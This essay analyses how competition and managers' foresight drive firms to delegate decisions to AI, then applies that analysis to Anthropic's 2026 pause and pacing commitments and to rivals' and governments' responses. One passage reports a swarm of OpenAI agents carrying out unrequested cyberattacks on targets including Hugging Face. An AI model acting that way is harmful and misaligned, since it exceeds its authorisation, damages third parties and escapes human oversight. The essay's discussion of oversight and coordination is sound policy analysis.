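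If nobody changes policy, the ratio of delegating to other output starts at one to nine and rises by a tenth each year. The delegating firms have 49.9% of the industry after 23 years and pass half in the 24th. Now suppose the other firms' managers see what is happening, and a fifth of the remaining non-delegators (again by output) switch each year:

| Year | Selection only | Selection and switching | Switching with no growth advantage |
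|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 11% | 29% | 28% |
| 2 | 12% | 45% | 42% |
| 3 | 13% | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | 22% | 95% | 90% |
| 24 | 52% | over 99% | over 99% |

With switching, the delegating firms' share passes half in the third year instead of the 24th. Foresight makes the change about eight times as fast because principals adjust without waiting to fail.

The right-hand column is more worrying. Even if managers switch because they expect an advantage that doesn't exist, delegating firms pass half of the industry in the third year. Managers only have to find the advantage plausible, and they could easily exaggerate it. In Dosi and colleagues' data, productivity explained less than a fifth of the differences in firms' sales growth. American factories that adopted AI became less productive at first. If delegating firms grew only 2% faster, selection alone would take 111 years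 to bring them past half, while switching would still take three.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how such an expectation can fulfil itself through what they call "anticipatory disinvestment". When a task looks likely to be automated, firms stop training people to do it and people stop learning it. A kettle maker might stop training lid designers this year because it expects AI systems to design better lids in five years. If the systems turn out to be only as good as the designers would have been, the firm will use them anyway, because it no longer has any designers. The firm will have replaced its designers because of a forecast, without comparing them with the systems, even though selection between the two would have favoured neither.

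### Growing alike

As managers switch and the firms in the example become alike, selection has less to act on, which is the same hiding effect as in the thrush example. The Price equation shows how much selection contributes each year. In the third year, the delegating firms' share rises by about 13 percentage points, of which selection contributes 2.4 and switching 10.6. In the 11th year, selection contributes only about half a point, because almost all the firms have already switched.

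Switching strengthens selection for the first few years, however. Selection, like biased copying, works fastest when about half the industry uses a method. Early switchers raise the share of firms that delegate from a tenth to about half, so selection contributes more than twice as much in the third year as in the first. It weakens only once most firms have made the same choice.

If all the firms delegate because they share a mistaken forecast, the market can't correct the mistake, as with Lo and Zhao's faulty evaluator. A few stubborn firms that kept their designers would therefore be useful to everyone else, although their rivals wouldn't pay them for it.

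### The same end by another route?

Nearly the whole industry eventually delegates whether or not firms switch, so foresight only speeds up the outcome. Someone who cares only about whether firms end up delegating might therefore consider selection irrelevant.

But the two routes lead to different ownership. If nobody switches, the firms that delegated first own 52% of the industry after 24 years. If a fifth of the others switch each year, those first firms own about 14%, because their rivals copied them instead of shrinking. Apart from the firms that held out, the methods in use by then are almost the same in both cases, but ownership is far more concentrated when nobody switches. Quick learning by the other principals is therefore better for anyone worried about a few principals gaining power, but worse for anyone worried about people giving up decisions.

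The routes also differ in how much time they leave for legislation. A legislature that takes four years to pass a law could act early in the slow version. In the fast version, delegation would be normal before such a law took effect, and most firms would have reason to oppose the law.

### Changing what pays

Principals who foresee where competition is leading can also try to change what it rewards. If a rule cancels the 10% advantage and nobody switches, the delegating firms' share stays at a tenth for as long as the rule lasts.

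To hold back selection alone, a rule only has to remove most of the advantage, but when managers act on foresight, it also has to be credible. If they expect a later government to repeal the rule, they may go on switching at the same rate, and delegation will pass half in the third year despite the rule. If they believe in the rule and don't switch, even one that leaves some of the advantage in place is effective. If a rule cut the advantage from 10% to 1%, for example, selection would take 221 years to bring the delegating firms past half.

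Kulveit and colleagues suggest several such rules, including compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and taxes on AI revenue that subsidise human participation. They expect these to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more firms gain by getting round it. And if some countries give up the economic benefits to protect their people's influence, the countries where people have the least influence may end up with the strongest economies.

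That last argument extends the example to countries. If nine countries in ten adopt the rule, and the tenth grows 10% faster without it, its economy will make up more than half of the world's in the 24th year. Kulveit and colleagues draw on two studies of this kind of competition. Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military rivalry limits what societies can become in the long run, even if each is free to make uncompetitive choices for a while. MacInnes and colleagues wrote more bluntly that under competition, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

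Selection among countries must be slow, though, because there are only about 200 of them, they rarely disappear, and few have ever kept a 10% lead in growth for 24 years. Governments are more likely to drop a rule because they fear falling behind than because a rival has replaced them. Unlike kettle makers, they can also tax imports from the country without the rule, refuse to sell it equipment, or sign a treaty with it. So foresight makes a rule hard to keep, but it could also help governments agree on one.

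### What learning leaves behind

This argument is an inference from these examples, and nobody seems to have tested it on firms that use AI. Most principals don't mind how their firm designs lids, so they will copy a better method once they can see that it is more profitable. Aims are harder to change. A founder who wants her town to keep its factory won't close it even if an AI system correctly calculates that moving would raise profits. She will have the system run the factory as well as it can where it is. If so, learning should remove most of the differences in methods, and selection should act mainly on the aims that principals refuse to change.

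Suppose that in the same industry a tenth of firms already delegate and another tenth never will, because their owners think people should make the decisions. The remaining eight tenths are indifferent, and each year a fifth of those that haven't yet switched do so. After ten years about 90% of the industry delegates. Indifferent firms that haven't yet switched make up 5%, and the refusers 6%. By year 20 nearly all the indifferent firms have switched, and the refusers are down to about 2%. Learning explains most of the change in the first ten years. After that, almost all the change comes from the slow shrinking of firms whose owners refuse to delegate, which is selection on an aim.

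Selection on aims needn't become faster when firms copy each other's methods. If differences in method give firms' growth rates a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and unrelated differences in aims give them one of 2, the variances are 16 and 4, so aims account for a fifth of the total. If copying then cuts the standard deviation from methods to 1 point, aims account for four fifths. Their share rises only because growth varies less with method, and an owner who wants to grow quickly still gains on the others at the same rate as before.

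Obedient AI systems could also make aims matter more in absolute terms. Kulveit and colleagues note that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders, which keeps governments closer to what people will accept. Employees similarly work slowly on plans they think are wrong. A principal whose staff are AI systems would meet less of this resistance, so the principal's aims, whether ruthless or generous, would have their full effect on what the firm does. If ruthless firms then grew faster, selection in their favour would speed up.

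The inference depends on some aims being fixed, but few stay fixed. Owners retire, heirs sell, and shareholders replace chief executives. When a board replaces a cautious manager with an ambitious one, the firm seems from outside to have changed its aims, but the change comes from selection among managers. People also take many of their aims from those around them, so if a whole industry delegates for 20 years, the next generation of owners may find it odd to object.

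### Anthropic's pause pledge

AI developers are the principals with the most practice at foreseeing this competition. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

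Anthropic changed its own rule with its rivals in mind, before the old rule had put it out of business. This was adaptation rather than selection among companies. Anthropic resembles the firms in the example that switch because they see where the industry is going.

However, this case is a problem for the inference about aims, because a promise to pause sounds like an aim that a principal would refuse to change, and Anthropic changed it. The aim may have been safe AI and the pledge only a method, which loses its point if less careful companies carry on during the pause. But anything a principal gives up can afterwards be called a method, which makes the inference too easy to defend. A fair test would have to ask principals in advance which commitments they would keep at a loss, then check whether they kept them.

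### The call to slow down

In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the American government to do more about AI risks. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei called the policies safety advocates had sought until then, such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports, "not enough".

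By September, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress had sped up sharply since the summer. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states.

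Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, whatever its rivals did. The limits on pace were to be coordinated, which Amodei thought would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This is the rule from the delegation example. He was trying to change the rewards so that a company wouldn't lose ground by being careful. The evaluators would make such a rule more credible, because each company could learn whether the others were following it.

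Amodei's rivals replied quickly. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who founded xAI, wrote "Dario is right". The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that Altman told employees OpenAI was open to slowing down but that he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. If he meant it, OpenAI would have preferred to slow down but expected its competitors not to, and its pace would be weak evidence of its aims.

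Governments were less willing. According to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side treated the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that Amodei himself wanted any slowdown to stop China from overtaking the United States and its allies, and supported limits on selling advanced chips to China. So the attempt to change the rewards for companies was hindered by competition between the states that would have to enforce it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* was pessimistic about companies too. It contrasts the rival biologists who agreed on limits to DNA research at the 1975 Asilomar conference with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under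 pressure to catch up with Airbus.

### A six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January so that it could better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others were to follow. The company would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable.

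Anthropic gave up progress by delaying training without a promise from anyone else, which neither adaptation to competition nor a change in the rewards explains. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay is half of a three-month lead. A delay also loses more progress when the field is moving faster. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would give up about as much progress as it would have in 12 weeks the year before. Anthropic gave up less, because its smaller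 research projects continued.

The newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can tell whether Anthropic will keep to this aim. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough. New products had meanwhile arrived on time. But in the prospectus for its share sale, filed in October, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors. Since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The warning is also evidence that the company expected its caution to put it at a disadvantage.

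Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded for 11 days, rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that investors reward caution, because an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. If investors or customers really did prefer a careful developer, it would lose less from a delay than in the example, and selection might even favour it.

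Anthropic has long pursued what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes one of his methods. Amodei asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Anthropic thus uses competition for staff to change its rivals' behaviour. thezvi objects that a company has to stay near the front to have this influence, so it also encourages its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Rivals can also copy a promise more easily than they can do what is needed to keep it. thezvi reports that developers were giving the embedded evaluators less than the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

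Selection on aims may already be acting on AI companies' staff. Singh reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September, warning that companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", two weeks after the safety researcher Joe Benton left. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, of whom 300 want it to slow down. If a fifth of those 300 resign in a year and only a twentieth of the others do, the share who want to slow down falls from 30% to 26.5%, although nobody has changed their mind. Two resignations can't show that this is happening, and recruits who choose a company for its caution would push the share the other way. Companies could check, because they know who has left and who has joined.

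It is too early to say whether selection still matters in competition between the AI companies. Selection would mean that careful developers lost ground to less careful ones, and no figures yet show that. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that Google had released four frontier models since mid-October. One would expect this if Google had not slowed down, but it would count as selection only if Google gained market share because it had not slowed down.

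### Rules for everybody

Amodei's sequel asks Congress to make some of Anthropic's measures compulsory. Mynavi News lists five principles, under which developers would have to assess risks before training, internal use and release, undergo independent testing and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. Authorities could block models whose safety doesn't match their abilities. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. OpenAI responded within hours, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

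These proposals try to change the rewards, and critics say they would do so in the proposers' favour. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that rules written for companies with many lawyers let the leaders shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also objected that the essay doesn't explain who would keep the regulators honest. Kulveit and colleagues give his complaint some support, since they expect companies to use their growing economic power to shape policy. But the proposed duties fall on companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up making videos would mostly escape them. His complaint applies better to a new company trying to reach the frontier, which would have to pay for audits before it had much revenue.

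A waiting period would apply to every leading company in the United States, so none would lose ground to another, but they could lose ground to developers outside the law. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a company nine months ahead waited three months in each generation and its foreign rivals never waited, its lead would be gone after three generations. That is probably too pessimistic, because rivals who learn from the leader's models would slow down when the leader did, and safety research could continue during the wait. Export controls on chips could slow those rivals further. But a government that expected to lose even part of the lead might drop the rule before any foreign rival had overtaken its companies.
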